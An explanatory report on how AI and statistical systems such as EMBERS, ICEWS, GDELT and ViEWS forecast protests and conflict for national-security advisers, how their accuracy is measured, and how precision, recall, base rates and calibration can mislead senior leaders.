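# AI forecasts of social behaviour in national-security advice: how they are made, what they show and how leaders misread them

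## What it means to forecast social behaviour for national security

Governments try to anticipate what groups of people and their leaders will do, such as whether crowds will fill a capital's main square, whether officers will attempt a coup, or how a foreign president will answer a threat. The United States has built statistical models for this work since the 1990s. More recently, its intelligence agencies have added language models, which are AI systems, such as Claude or GPT, trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The output of these systems can pass through several steps and end up in advice to a senior leader. In this report, a senior leader is a minister, commander, agency head or head of government who makes decisions using advice that others prepare.

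### From a question to a decision

Suppose a foreign minister asks whether mass protests will break out in a neighbouring country's capital within the next 30 days. She has a visit planned there, and an embassy full of staff and their families to think about. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Her question has no definite answer until an analyst decides how many people make a protest "mass", whether three marches of 4,000 on the same day count as one of 12,000, and whose reporting will settle whether a mass protest happened. A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen within a defined place and time, so nobody can make one until these points are settled. "The situation is tense" is not a forecast, because no outcome could show it to be wrong.

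Developers then collect past cases with known outcomes, along with information that was available beforehand, such as news reports, food prices and social-media posts calling for a march on a certain date. They fit the model to these training data so that it captures which signs tended to come before protests. When they run it on this month's news, it produces a probability of protest, say 20%.

Whether 20% is high depends on the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens in similar cases. If the capital saw protests of this size in 6 of the last 120 months, the base rate is 5%. A 20% forecast is four times that rate, but it also means an 80% chance that the visit passes without such a protest. An adviser who reports only one of these facts biases the decision.

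Next the analyst considers the 20% alongside embassy cables and her own knowledge of the country, and writes a paragraph concluding that protests remain unlikely but the risk has risen sharply. Other agencies comment on it and a superior approves it. According to a 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, an American outlet for national-security commentary, an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for this coordination and approval. A policy adviser turns the paragraph into a written recommendation, perhaps to postpone the visit and send the families home. The minister reads that page among many others and decides. By then the page may no longer include the 20%, the definition of "mass" or the 30-day limit.

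Few public documents follow a real model along this route, but the Pentagon briefing *Sociocultural Behavior Analysis and Modeling Technologies for a Phase 0 World* (Schmorrow, 2013) follows one at least as far as the leader's desk. It reports that US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, used a crisis-forecasting system called W-ICEWS across many of its directorates and to prepare the commander's travel book. It quotes the commander, General Douglas Fraser, as saying "W-ICEWS is my ISR", meaning his intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The briefing came from an office that was arguing for more money for such research, so the praise deserves less weight. It gives no example of a forecast that changed a decision.

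The people who build forecasting models often know little about how they are used. "We do our models but then throw them over the wall," the political scientist Philip Schrodt once remarked. Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, took this remark as the starting point for a warning in *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020). She argued that it would become increasingly risky to predict social behaviour with AI and base recommendations to senior leaders on the predictions unless the policy community learned how the systems work. Leaders might otherwise rely too heavily on estimates whose limits they did not understand. She did not want governments to give up the tools, and saw great utility in systems whose developers disclose their assumptions and data.

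### Why a crowd is not a fuel pump

Roff limited her warning to forecasts of social behaviour and excluded forecasts of when an aircraft part will fail from use, corrosion or heat. Excluding them makes sense because an air force has many near-identical fuel pumps, all subject to the same physics, and engineers can run one on a bench until it breaks. Uprisings are few and differ from one another, and nobody can ethically stage one to study its causes. A forecast of a protest can also change what happens, since a government that hears of it may arrest the organisers, while a pump's wear doesn't depend on what mechanics expect.

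Recognising a person or an object in an image is a different task from forecasting. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, applies computer vision to military imagery to identify what a picture shows now. An analyst who doubts the result can look at the picture or ask for another one. Analysts cannot check a forecast this way, because the behaviour has not happened yet. As an example of confusing the two tasks, Roff cites researchers who tried to predict from photographs of faces whether someone was a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on what they do, which no facial feature shows.

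The confusion matters to leaders because AI's reputation for doing one task well can easily lead them to trust it with another. According to The Cipher Brief, AI synthesised targeting data for strikes on roughly 13,000 targets during the 38-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Even if the report is accurate, a commander cannot infer from it whether similar software can forecast how Iranians will behave after the strikes.

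Social forecasts are also harder to check. Scoring a forecast requires ground truth, the record of what happened. For the pump this is a maintenance log, but for protests someone has to read the newspapers and decide which reports describe the same event, which is slow and leaves room for dispute.

### Thirty years of government programmes

The longest-running American effort began in 1994, when the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force, later the Political Instability Task Force, at the request of Vice President Al Gore. Its researchers, most of them academics, assembled hundreds of indicators for each country and year from 1955 onward. Experts marked each country in each year as stable or as a case of regime crisis, ethnic war, genocide or revolution. Marshall (2008), a member of the group, wrote in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* that it aimed to anticipate serious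 instability two years in advance.

Infant mortality was one of the best predictors. In *Trends in Social Science Methods Relevant to Intelligence Analysis*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Bennett (2017) stressed that it is a predictor and not a cause. Marshall noted that many of the indicators rise and fall together and are largely interchangeable, which is partly why a model can forecast tolerably well with variables that explain very little.

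The task force is also an early example of overstated accuracy. In *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, Gary King and Langche Zeng thought highly of the task force's data but found methodological errors that made its forecast probabilities too large and its claims of performance exaggerated. Bennett reported that by 2017 the group had moved to machine learning and was testing its models on cases held back from training. Its first attempts to use more detailed, near-real-time data had not yet greatly improved on the older models.

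Two years is a long horizon for a commander, and the defence department wanted shorter-range forecasts. In October 2007 its research agency DARPA gave Lockheed Martin $1.3 million for the first 15 months of work on part of the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS, which draws on a running record of events in the news. Lockheed Martin (2007) wrote in its announcement that ICEWS would let commanders predict events of interest with greater than 80 percent accuracy, a target set before the work began. By the developers' own count, published by the military communications association AFCEA, they later built 100 forecasting models for 177 countries. A Lockheed manager told AFCEA that the purpose was to provide a kind of peripheral vision that would catch trouble in places nobody was watching.

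A worldwide version, W-ICEWS, reached Pacific Command and Southern Command in 2010 and 2011. Schmorrow praised it in a 2013 briefing, but he still listed forecasting instability "accurately, reliably, and with enough time to take action" among the hard technical challenges. This suggests that the system had not met its original target in any way that would matter to a commander.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, tried two quite different approaches. Its Open Source Indicators programme funded EMBERS, a system that more than seventy academics at ten institutions built to forecast civil unrest, disease outbreaks and election results from public data, at first in Latin America. Roff examined EMBERS more closely than the other systems, and she points out that although it issued forecasts for several years, it was "deployed" only as a research activity.

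IARPA also sought forecasts from people. From 2011 it sponsored tournaments in which participants gave probabilities for geopolitical questions and the organisers scored them against events. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led the Good Judgment Project, whose most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. According to Bennett, the best of them, with training and shared information, outperformed both computer algorithms and analysts with access to classified material. By 2017 the project was running a hybrid contest that combined people with algorithms. Superforecasters have since become the usual benchmark for language models' forecasts.

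China has done similar work, but less of it is on the public record. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built what it calls a geopolitical environment simulation and prediction platform, meant to assess risks such as political upheaval or terrorist attacks and eventually to recommend a response. In the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour*, an unnamed associate researcher at the academy said that the foreign ministry was using an early version, which had vetted "nearly all foreign investment projects" in recent years. The ministry confirmed only a plan to use AI in diplomacy. The headline's claim of immunity is also doubtful, since researchers told the newspaper that an operator can change the results by altering some parameters.

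### What agencies use in 2025 and 2026

The confirmed use closest to forecasting behaviour is at the CIA, whose analysts have long written profiles of foreign leaders to predict what they will do. The agency now has a chatbot that plays those leaders and answers analysts' questions. In *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, confirmed on the record that the tool was in production. He praised how cheaply and quickly the agency had deployed it, but did not say how closely its answers match what the real leaders go on to do.

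Far more analysts use Osiris, a CIA platform that summarises public and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. All 18 American intelligence agencies use it, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. Osiris helps analysts read rather than forecast, but its summaries determine which facts an analyst sees before she makes her own forecast. Mulchandani told Fortune (2024) that it was still early days, and that analysts must be able to trace every piece of information to its source beyond doubt.

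The agency's plans go further. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for analysts on 9 April 2026. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are the conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment, and often the only part a busy leader reads. An analyst who edits a judgment drafted by AI starts with the software's wording, including whether an event is described as "unlikely" or "a rising risk".

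Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than the wording in Defense One, which does not describe the report as written without humans. The public account of his speech does not give the report's subject, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained a forecast.

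ExecutiveBiz reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network and is exploring the use of AI to sift open sources. It also mentions that the White House told defence and intelligence agencies in a June 2026 memo to adopt AI faster. None of this is evidence of forecasting. The essay in The Cipher Brief lists "machine-assisted forecasting" among what intelligence agencies will need to provide, which suggests that its author does not regard it as routine yet. Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude, since W-ICEWS also ran on classified networks.

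Britain's best-documented project is Project STRONG, a small three-month prototype worth just under £227,000. Dunlop (2026) reported on it in the UK Defence Journal, citing a Ministry of Defence notice of 4 June. The software is meant to combine intelligence on one platform and generate courses of action in the cyber, information and supply-chain domains, with people in control of what follows. The ministry said that the contract "does not constitute full scale rollout or commitment". The quality of a course of action depends on the guess about how the other side will respond, so a system of this kind may well rely on forecasts of behaviour that are never stated as probabilities.

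Other British contracts are easy to mistake for forecasting. The ministry's £240 million deal with Palantir, which TechRadar reported, is for data analytics. In ADS's *Adarga awarded expanded Defence Support AI contract* (2025), the British software company Adarga announced that the ministry had renewed its contract for software that identifies threats to military supply chains. The claim of "demonstrable success" in that announcement is the company's own.

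Mantic, a London start-up, sells forecasts. When it launched publicly in August 2025, UKTN (2025) reported that it hoped to guide major decisions by governments and companies, and that its example question was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027. A year later, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, mentioned that Mantic "has also worked for the British government". It did not say which department Mantic worked for, what the questions were or what anyone did with the answers.

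## How forecasts are built from news reports and social media

Forecasters of unrest and war build two main kinds of system. A warning system searches the day's news and social media for signs of a particular protest, then predicts its city and date, as EMBERS did. A risk model uses past violence, population, form of government and similar data to calculate a figure for every country for each coming month. ViEWS, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is a public example. For both kinds, people or software must first turn news reports into data, and many of the errors arise in that step.

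### One message on its way to a warning

EMBERS, short for Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates, began issuing warnings in November 2012 and covered ten Latin American countries. It ran day and night, and nobody checked its warnings before they went out. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes four stages: the system collected messages (ingest), added structure to them (enrichment), ran prediction models on them and merged the results (fusion).

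An invented message illustrates what happened at each stage. On Monday 3 March 2014, a teacher in Asunción, the capital of Paraguay, posts in Spanish on Twitter: "The union is calling us to march this Friday in the square against the wage freeze."

EMBERS took in about 15 gigabytes a day of tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates and other public data. To pick out the teacher's tweet, it had to work out that the tweet was about Paraguay. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and the people who sent them tended to own smartphones and be better off. The developers therefore also searched user profiles and the text of tweets for place names. The teacher's profile mentioned Asunción, so EMBERS included the tweet.

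In the enrichment step, software identifies the language of each text, reduces each word to its dictionary form and marks the names of people, places and organisations. A date program turns "this Friday" in a tweet into 7 March 2014, and a location program assigns the tweet to Asunción. News articles are harder to place because one article may mention the city the reporter wrote from, the newspaper's home town and the scene of the protest.

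Five prediction models then process the incoming data. The most relevant here, the planned-protest model, searches messages for phrases from a multilingual list, such as "plan to strike", and keeps those that contain a listed phrase and a future date in the same sentence. A tweet also needs at least 20 retweets, which prevents one person's idea from triggering an alert. If colleagues retweet the teacher's message 60 times, it passes this threshold, and a classifier then assigns the protesters to the category "education" and their reason to "employment and wages".

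The other four models look for different signs. The volume model counts hundreds of protest-related words in tweets and news and combines the counts with exchange rates, event data and use of Tor, a network that hides who is browsing. It uses a form of regression that discards inputs that add little. Another model starts from a few words such as "protest" and "march", finds the terms that appear alongside them, and repeats the search until the list stops changing. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in Venezuela in 2014 this search turned up toilet paper, whose shortage was bringing people onto the streets. A cascade model tracks a topic as it spreads from one Twitter user to the next. The baseline model takes combinations of place, protest type, group and weekday that occurred at least twice in the past three months and predicts that they will occur again.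 It does not use current messages.

The forecasting system EMBERS may generate two alerts for the same march if sources, such as a local newspaper, give different dates. During fusion, it treats two alerts as one event if their dates are no more than two days apart and they agree on everything else, and it updates the earlier alert. When a model cannot supply a city or a group, EMBERS fills in the most common one from past records. It may also replace an improbable city with a more likely one nearby. A final model estimates the quality of each alert, and EMBERS drops those below a threshold.

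In this case, EMBERS might forecast a non-violent protest over wages by education workers in Asunción on 7 March 2014, with a probability of 0.85. It emailed about 40 such warnings a day to IARPA and to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that scored them. The developers built an audit trail that let analysts trace a warning back to the messages and models behind it. Without it, they couldn't tell whether "Asunción" came from a tweet or from patterns in past protests.

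Muthiah and colleagues reproduce a real warning that forecast a violent protest by business people in Caracas on 18 February 2014. Its sources included an article from the day before. The warning also mentioned a march by supporters on the Interior Ministry planned for the 18th. It gave a p-value to fourteen decimal places and dated an accusation by President Maduro to December 2014, ten months after the protest.

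### What counted as a hit

MITRE's analysts read newspapers of record in the ten countries and compiled the Gold Standard Report, a monthly catalogue of protests. A warning could match a protest in this catalogue if EMBERS had sent it before the newspaper reported the protest, the predicted country was correct, and the predicted date was within seven days of the actual date. An optional rule also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

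A reader of the warning would probably expect a closer match than the three basic conditions require. If the Asunción teachers called off their march and farmers blocked a road 400 kilometres away on 12 March, the warning about the teachers could still count as correct under those conditions. A separate quality score, which awards up to one point each for date, place, type of event and group, would give this pairing about 1 out of 4.

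The 0.85 is therefore the estimated chance that the warning will match some protest in the catalogue. Anyone who takes 0.85 as the chance that teachers will march in Asunción on Friday will be too confident.

The developers wanted to "beat the news", so they measured lead time as the number of days from the warning to the newspaper report. If the teachers march on Friday and the newspaper reports it on Saturday, Monday's warning has a lead time of five days, although it gave the police only four days' notice.

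Muthiah and colleagues published EMBERS's results alongside IARPA's targets. Precision is the share of warnings that matched an event, and recall is the share of events the system warned of.

| Measure | Result, month 12 | Result, month 24 | Result, month 36 | Target, month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days | 7 days |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
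| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

By the third year, nearly nine in ten EMBERS warnings matched a protest, and the system had warned of about four in five protests. Precision (the first figure) and recall (the second) moved in opposite directions partly by choice, because the developers could make the system issue more or fewer warnings. Some analysts wanted many warnings to sift for themselves, while others, who studied one country, wanted only reliable ones.

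EMBERS's accuracy also varied widely between countries. Overall, in the 2014 paper, 69% of its warnings matched a protest (precision), it caught 82% of protests (recall), and its average lead time was 8.88 days. In Brazil, it caught every protest, but fewer than half its warnings matched one. In Colombia, 94% of its warnings matched a protest, but it missed about four protests in ten.

These numbers deserve more trust than most developers' claims because EMBERS sent its forecasts in advance and outsiders scored them. But the ten countries had hundreds of protests a month between them, so a loose matching rule makes hits easy. EMBERS should therefore be compared with a method that only repeats the recent past. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the baseline model alone reached an average quality of 3.0, against 3.11 for the whole system, though no single model issued enough warnings to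 match the system's recall. In ordinary months a simple base-rate method performed about as well as EMBERS, but EMBERS did better in months of upheaval and when the scoring required the right location. In 2013 it also produced almost twice as many perfect matches as the base-rate method.

Much of that advantage came from protests announced in advance. During the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013, around 68% of EMBERS's alerts came from its planned-protest model. The 2014 paper presented these protests as a success, but two years later Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged that EMBERS had missed the initial rise and caught the later growth. The software could find the later protests because people were by then publishing dates and meeting points.

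Traditional media mattered more to the forecasts than the publicity around Twitter might suggest. When the developers used only social media, lead time fell by 55%, because calls to protest often appeared in news and blogs first. Recall fell by 33% when they removed social media.

Some of the worst misses came from the enrichment stage. In early 2015 the developers replaced the date program with one that did not support Portuguese, and adapted it by translating its Spanish rules. The translated rules worked poorly, the planned-protest model missed many dates, and EMBERS missed the sudden growth of protests that drew around a million Brazilians in March. EMBERS also failed to anticipate the size of the protests in Mexico on 1 December 2014. Organisers had been using the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software did not recognise as a date. An adviser who saw few warnings for Brazil in March 2015 could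 not have told from the number alone that the software was failing to recognise dates.

### Risk by country and month

The basic unit of a risk model is the country-month, a row of data describing one country in one month. For example, a row might record 12 deaths in fighting last month, 90 over the past year, 3 just across the border, an infant mortality of 48 per thousand births and a low score for the fairness of elections. To forecast six months ahead, developers train the model on thousands of old rows, each paired with the number of deaths six months later.

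Developers must ensure that each row of data contains only what was known at the time. For this reason, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a model for forecasting deaths in conflict, uses earlier values of every predictor. Its inputs include past deaths, the time since the last violent event, violence nearby, drought, population and infant mortality.

ViEWS is the benchmark for that model and several others. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (*ViEWS*, 2019) designed it to be public and transparent. It makes monthly forecasts up to 36 months ahead for countries and for smaller areas within them. At first it estimated only whether there would be conflict. A third version, which Britain's Foreign Office helped to fund, also forecasts the number of deaths, according to the *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022). Planners learn more from a forecast of deaths, because a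 yes-or-no forecast does not distinguish a border skirmish from a full-scale war if both pass the threshold for conflict.

The ViEWS team released more than 2,000 variables for a forecasting competition in 2020. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) used 653 of them, including 129 on political regimes from the Varieties of Democracy project, which scores countries on features such as free elections. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) reports that the team supplied 123 variables for a later competition, covering conflict history, politics, economics, population and environment.

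It is less clear how much most of these variables contribute. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) presents a model that uses only past patterns of conflict. Over a 36-month forecasting window, it outperformed a ViEWS model with all the social and geographical components, and only ViEWS's best ensemble, which combines several models, did marginally better. This is consistent with the results of the CIA's task force, whose indicators were largely interchangeable, and of EMBERS, where forecasting a repeat of recent protests worked almost as well as everything else in quiet months. Regime scores and infant mortality change slowly, so they can help to distinguish dangerous countries from safe ones but are of little use for predicting the month in which fighting will start.

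A risk model forecasts a level of violence, but not particular events such as a battle on a given date or a leader's decision. PRIO announced that, for 2026, ViEWS predicted the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian territories, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Polskie Radio gave the estimates as 28,300 for Ukraine, 7,700 for Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 4,300 for Sudan. The war in Ukraine is already known, but an aid agency may well use an estimate of its scale.

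### Word lists and other proxies

Many inputs to both designs are proxies, measurable things that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Infant mortality stands in for poverty and weak government. Use of Tor stands in for people's wish to hide their online activity, but it may rise because activists fear arrest or because the government has blocked a popular website. A model can forecast well with a proxy while the relationship holds, but it cannot detect that the reason for the relationship has changed.

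Roff's main example was the measurement of emotion. She wrote that EMBERS scored text with the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang of the University of Florida published in 1999. They showed introductory psychology students between 100 and 150 words each and asked them to mark their reactions on a nine-point scale. They averaged the answers to give each word a score for pleasure, arousal and dominance (how far the reader feels in control). EMBERS's developers translated the list into Spanish and Portuguese. When a listed word appeared in a message, the software recorded its scores as evidence of the writer's feelings.

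Using those students' answers to forecast a protest in Caracas involves many steps that could go wrong. The students, aged 18 to 20, reported how they felt on reading single words, and the software used their answers to estimate how a stranger felt while writing a sentence. "Diploma" and "graduate" scored among the highest, unsurprisingly for raters who were working towards a degree. The religious words were all Christian, which Roff thought might matter less in Latin America than in the Middle East and North Africa, where EMBERS later expanded. Even if the software correctly identified anger, it would not show whether the angry person was going to join a protest.

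Her criticism of ANEW as a measure of Latin American feeling is convincing, but it is harder to establish how much ANEW affected EMBERS's protest forecasts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not list an ANEW score among the inputs to any of their five protest models. The closest input is the average tone that the GDELT database assigns to news events, one of many inputs to the volume model. The planned-protest model, which produced most of the alerts in Brazil, used phrases and dates and relied little on emotion. EMBERS could still have found the march in Asunción even if the word list had been worthless. The greater danger is that an explanation such as "anger is rising in the capital" sounds like an observation of people's minds but may be based on a translated word list.

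### Turning news into event data

Event data are records of who did what to whom, when and where, which people or programs extract from news reports. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which US Secretary of State John Kerry complains about Russia's support for Syria's president. The resulting record is "US government, disapprove, Russian government". "Disapprove" is one of the 20 main categories of action in a scheme called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). A separate scale can give each action a score for how hostile or cooperative it is.

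Two large databases automatically recorded events from news reports around the world. ICEWS, the Pentagon programme, produced event records for its own forecasting models, and its developers filtered the news to get cleaner data. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is a project by the researcher Kalev Leetaru. It is designed to cover as many events as possible, even if that lets in more false records. GDELT only records events, which others may then use to make forecasts, although Roff describes both databases as systems for forecasting crises.

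Programs that match words to a dictionary make errors that no human reader would. In *EMBERS AutoGSR*, Saraf and Ramakrishnan found that GDELT had recorded a protest because Pope Francis hoped to "demonstrate the power of prayer". ICEWS had recorded one because the Islamic State group had "demonstrated the firmness of its structure". ICEWS had also recorded a march that the Venezuelan opposition leader Henrique Capriles had called off.

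To test how common errors were in protest databases, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) first compared how many protests different databases recorded in Latin America over time. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The databases GDELT and ICEWS had correlations of 0.222 and 0.229 with the hand-coded Gold Standard Report, and only 0.317 with each other. Agreement improved when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and when the researchers counted by week or month instead of by day. The data may therefore be good enough to show that a country is in turmoil, but not what happened there on a particular day.

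Next they checked GDELT's protest records against the original articles. They started with 344,481 records that had a working link, then removed duplicates and articles that were unlikely to concern a current protest. Of the 113,932 records left, only 49.5% referred to actual protests. They calculated that 21% of GDELT's working links led to a true protest event. After a similar filter, about 80% of ICEWS records were protests, although ICEWS also contained duplicates.

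Two of the four authors, Wei Wang and Naren Ramakrishnan, had also helped to build EMBERS, and the Gold Standard Report they used for comparison was made for EMBERS. The developers of ICEWS cared more about strategic dealings between governments than about local marches. This difference in purpose may explain some of the disagreement, but it cannot explain the example of the Pope's prayer.

### Is 35.3% worse than a coin flip?

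According to Roff, this study also found that GDELT put events in the right category 16.2% of the time on average. She gives its highest accuracy as 35.3%, for protest, and calls this "worse than flipping a coin". Neither figure appears in the main article, which refers readers to a supplement for its tests of the other 19 categories.

The 50% accuracy of a coin toss is the wrong standard for these figures, even if they are correct, because CAMEO has 20 main categories rather than two. A program that picked a category at random would be right 5% of the time. An accuracy of 35.3% is about seven times that rate, and 16.2% is about three times. The categories differ in size, so a program that always chose the most common one would do better than 5%.

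Tossing a coin would also do badly at the narrower task. Saraf and Ramakrishnan estimate that among articles containing at least one protest word, about one reports a protest for every eight that do not. If someone tossed a coin to decide which of these articles to mark as protests, only about 11% of the marks would be right. By comparison, if the 35.3% is a precision, about one in three records marked "protest" really is one.

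Roff's practical conclusion holds even though her comparison is a bad one. A database in which two out of three protest records are false is a poor basis for telling a minister how many protests took place last week. It may still be useful for forecasting if the errors stay steady over time, because a model can learn that 300 records in a week is unusual for a given country even if no single record is reliable. But GDELT kept adding news sources, so a sudden rise in records might reflect the added sources rather than more protests.

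### Who keeps the score

All of these tests use the Gold Standard Report as ground truth. MITRE used 15 to 18 political scientists and other specialists to compile it, and the work took between 258 and 358 hours a week for ten countries. The record was careful, but it included only protests that newspapers of record had reported. If villagers blocked a road and no such newspaper mentioned it, a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

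To reduce the work of recording protests by hand, Saraf and Ramakrishnan built AutoGSR, which finds protest articles and proposes the date, place, reason and group for each. It cut the work to between 75 and 100 hours a week. Roff objected that an automated record could no longer serve as a gold standard, because the system producing it was itself probabilistic. This objection is fair for the fully automatic mode, but in the assisted mode people decide the final version, with at least two analysts checking every record and a third settling disagreements.

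The developers described AutoGSR's precision and recall as "near perfect", which overstates their results for October to December 2015. Both figures exceeded 0.8 in many countries and months, but in Argentina AutoGSR found only about half the protests that MITRE's analysts had recorded. In Brazil it found nearly all the recorded protests, but its precision was 0.27 in November and 0.21 in December. This was because a live news site had been added to its sources by mistake, and AutoGSR counted successive versions of a developing story as separate protests.

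The Brazilian error matters beyond AutoGSR because EMBERS's developers used AutoGSR's output both to score forecasts and to retrain the forecasting models. If nobody had noticed the faulty source, the developers would have retrained the baseline model on a record showing several times as many protests in Brazil as before, and it would have predicted more of them. Scored against the same record, those predictions would have counted as correct. Periodic checks against a hand-coded sample can expose such an error, which is how the developers found this one.

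### What language models change

The dictionary programs behind GDELT reasonably fit Roff's 2020 description of AI as unable to understand context in the text it processes. Language models handle context far better, and researchers who code political events have begun to use them. POLECAT, an event dataset meant to replace ICEWS, uses them to identify who carried out each action and who was its target.

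*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on news texts in which two parties were marked. For each text, the models had to choose which of 15 categories described what one party did to the other. The correct choice depends on contextual details that a word search misses, as with Capriles's cancelled march. An activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is making a threat, one who stages it is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding.

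The researchers scored the answers with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 for each category, then averages those numbers so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The models averaged 0.457 when given only the category names and 0.633 when given a detailed codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. They scored 0.914 on the simpler question of whether an action was cooperation or conflict. An older dictionary program scored well below the models that had a codebook.

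So the strong form of Roff's claim no longer holds. But a score of 0.633 still means many errors, and the best score in the comparison, 0.824, came from an earlier system for which experts wrote the test statements and a decision tree by hand. The four models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model may well do better, though this experiment cannot show by how much.

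He and colleagues also found a weakness that can't be seen from a single accuracy score. When they reversed the order of the entries in the detailed codebook, leaving every name and definition unchanged, 21.2% of the models' answers changed on a sample of 312 texts. A person who understood the rules would give the same answers in either order. The models' answers therefore seem to depend partly on how their instructions are ordered, even when those answers are fairly accurate on average.

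This gives forecasters a new version of the problem with GDELT's changing sources. If an agency rewrites its instructions or switches to another model in June, the number of recorded threats may jump that month even though the foreign government's behaviour has not changed. A risk model that uses those records could then raise its forecast. The agency can guard against this by recoding a sample of old articles after each change and comparing the results.

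The experiment also covers only one step of event coding. The researchers supplied the text and marked the two parties, so the models did not have to identify the parties, work out the date or recognise when several articles described the same event. Models that read more accurately may solve much of that, but they will not recover events that no newspaper reported.

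## What accuracy scores mean when events are rare

In any month, no war or coup begins in most countries. Someone who predicted "nothing will start" everywhere would be right almost every time without knowing anything about politics. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict wars or coups, even if its event data contain no errors.

### One thousand country-months

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 country-months, a conflict begins in 10, so the base rate is 1%. A model raises an alarm before 8 of the 10 onsets. It also raises an alarm in 5% of the 990 quiet months, or about 50 false alarms.

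| | A conflict begins | No conflict begins |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 50 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940 |

Precision and recall both come from this table:

precision = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 8 ÷ 58 ≈ 14%

recall = true alarms ÷ all onsets = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

When the model raises an alarm, the chance of conflict is 14%, so about six alarms in seven are false. A minister who hears that the model catches 80% of conflicts may well assume that the chance is 80%. If the model wrongly flags 20% of quiet months instead of 5%, it raises 198 false alarms and its precision falls to about 4%, while its recall is still 80%.

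Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is even less helpful. The model in the table is right in 948 cases out of 1,000, or about 95%. A model that always predicts "no" would never warn of an event, but it would be right in 990 cases, or 99%.

Precision is so low because quiet months outnumber onsets by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the onsets together. If the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet months that the model wrongly flags, then:

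precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The same model can therefore look excellent in one setting and poor in another. EMBERS's high precision depended partly on how common protests were in Latin America, so a forecast of coups, which are rarer, can't be expected to match it.

Precision and recall apply to yes-or-no alarms, but many models produce probabilities, so someone has to choose the level at which a probability becomes an alarm. A lower level catches more onsets and usually brings more false alarms. To judge the probabilities themselves, forecasters check calibration. A model is calibrated if the event happens in a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p.

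Nobody can check calibration on a single case. In May 2026 The Economist asked RAND, an American think-tank, what its AI forecasting system expected in Iran. The system put the chance of regime collapse or replacement by the end of the year at 20%, according to *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, the article as carried by Mint. Neither outcome would show that the figure was wrong, because a 20% forecast allows for both. To show that the system is calibrated at that level, RAND would need many forecasts of about 20%, of which about one in five came true.

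Calibration isn't enough either. A model that gives every one of the 1,000 country-months a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, yet it cannot tell a dangerous country from a safe one. The Brier score takes both qualities into account:

Brier score = the sum of (p − o)² over all forecasts ÷ the number of forecasts

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Saying 1% every time, which is the base rate here, scores 0.0099, which looks nearly perfect. Suppose the model in the table gives each flagged month a 14% chance and every other month 0.2%, matching the actual frequencies. It scores 0.0089, only about a tenth better than saying 1% every time, although it flagged 8 of the 10 onsets. If its developers mistake its 80% recall for a probability and give every flagged month an 80% chance,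 the score worsens to 0.034. A Brier score for rare events should therefore be reported with the score of a base-rate forecast on the same cases.

### Why beginnings are harder than continuations

Once a war is under way, last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* tested its model on August 2024 to July 2025. Anyone who had followed the previous year's news could have named the four places with the heaviest losses in that period: Ukraine (57,166 deaths), Israel and the Palestinian territories (17,427), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537) and Sudan (10,506).

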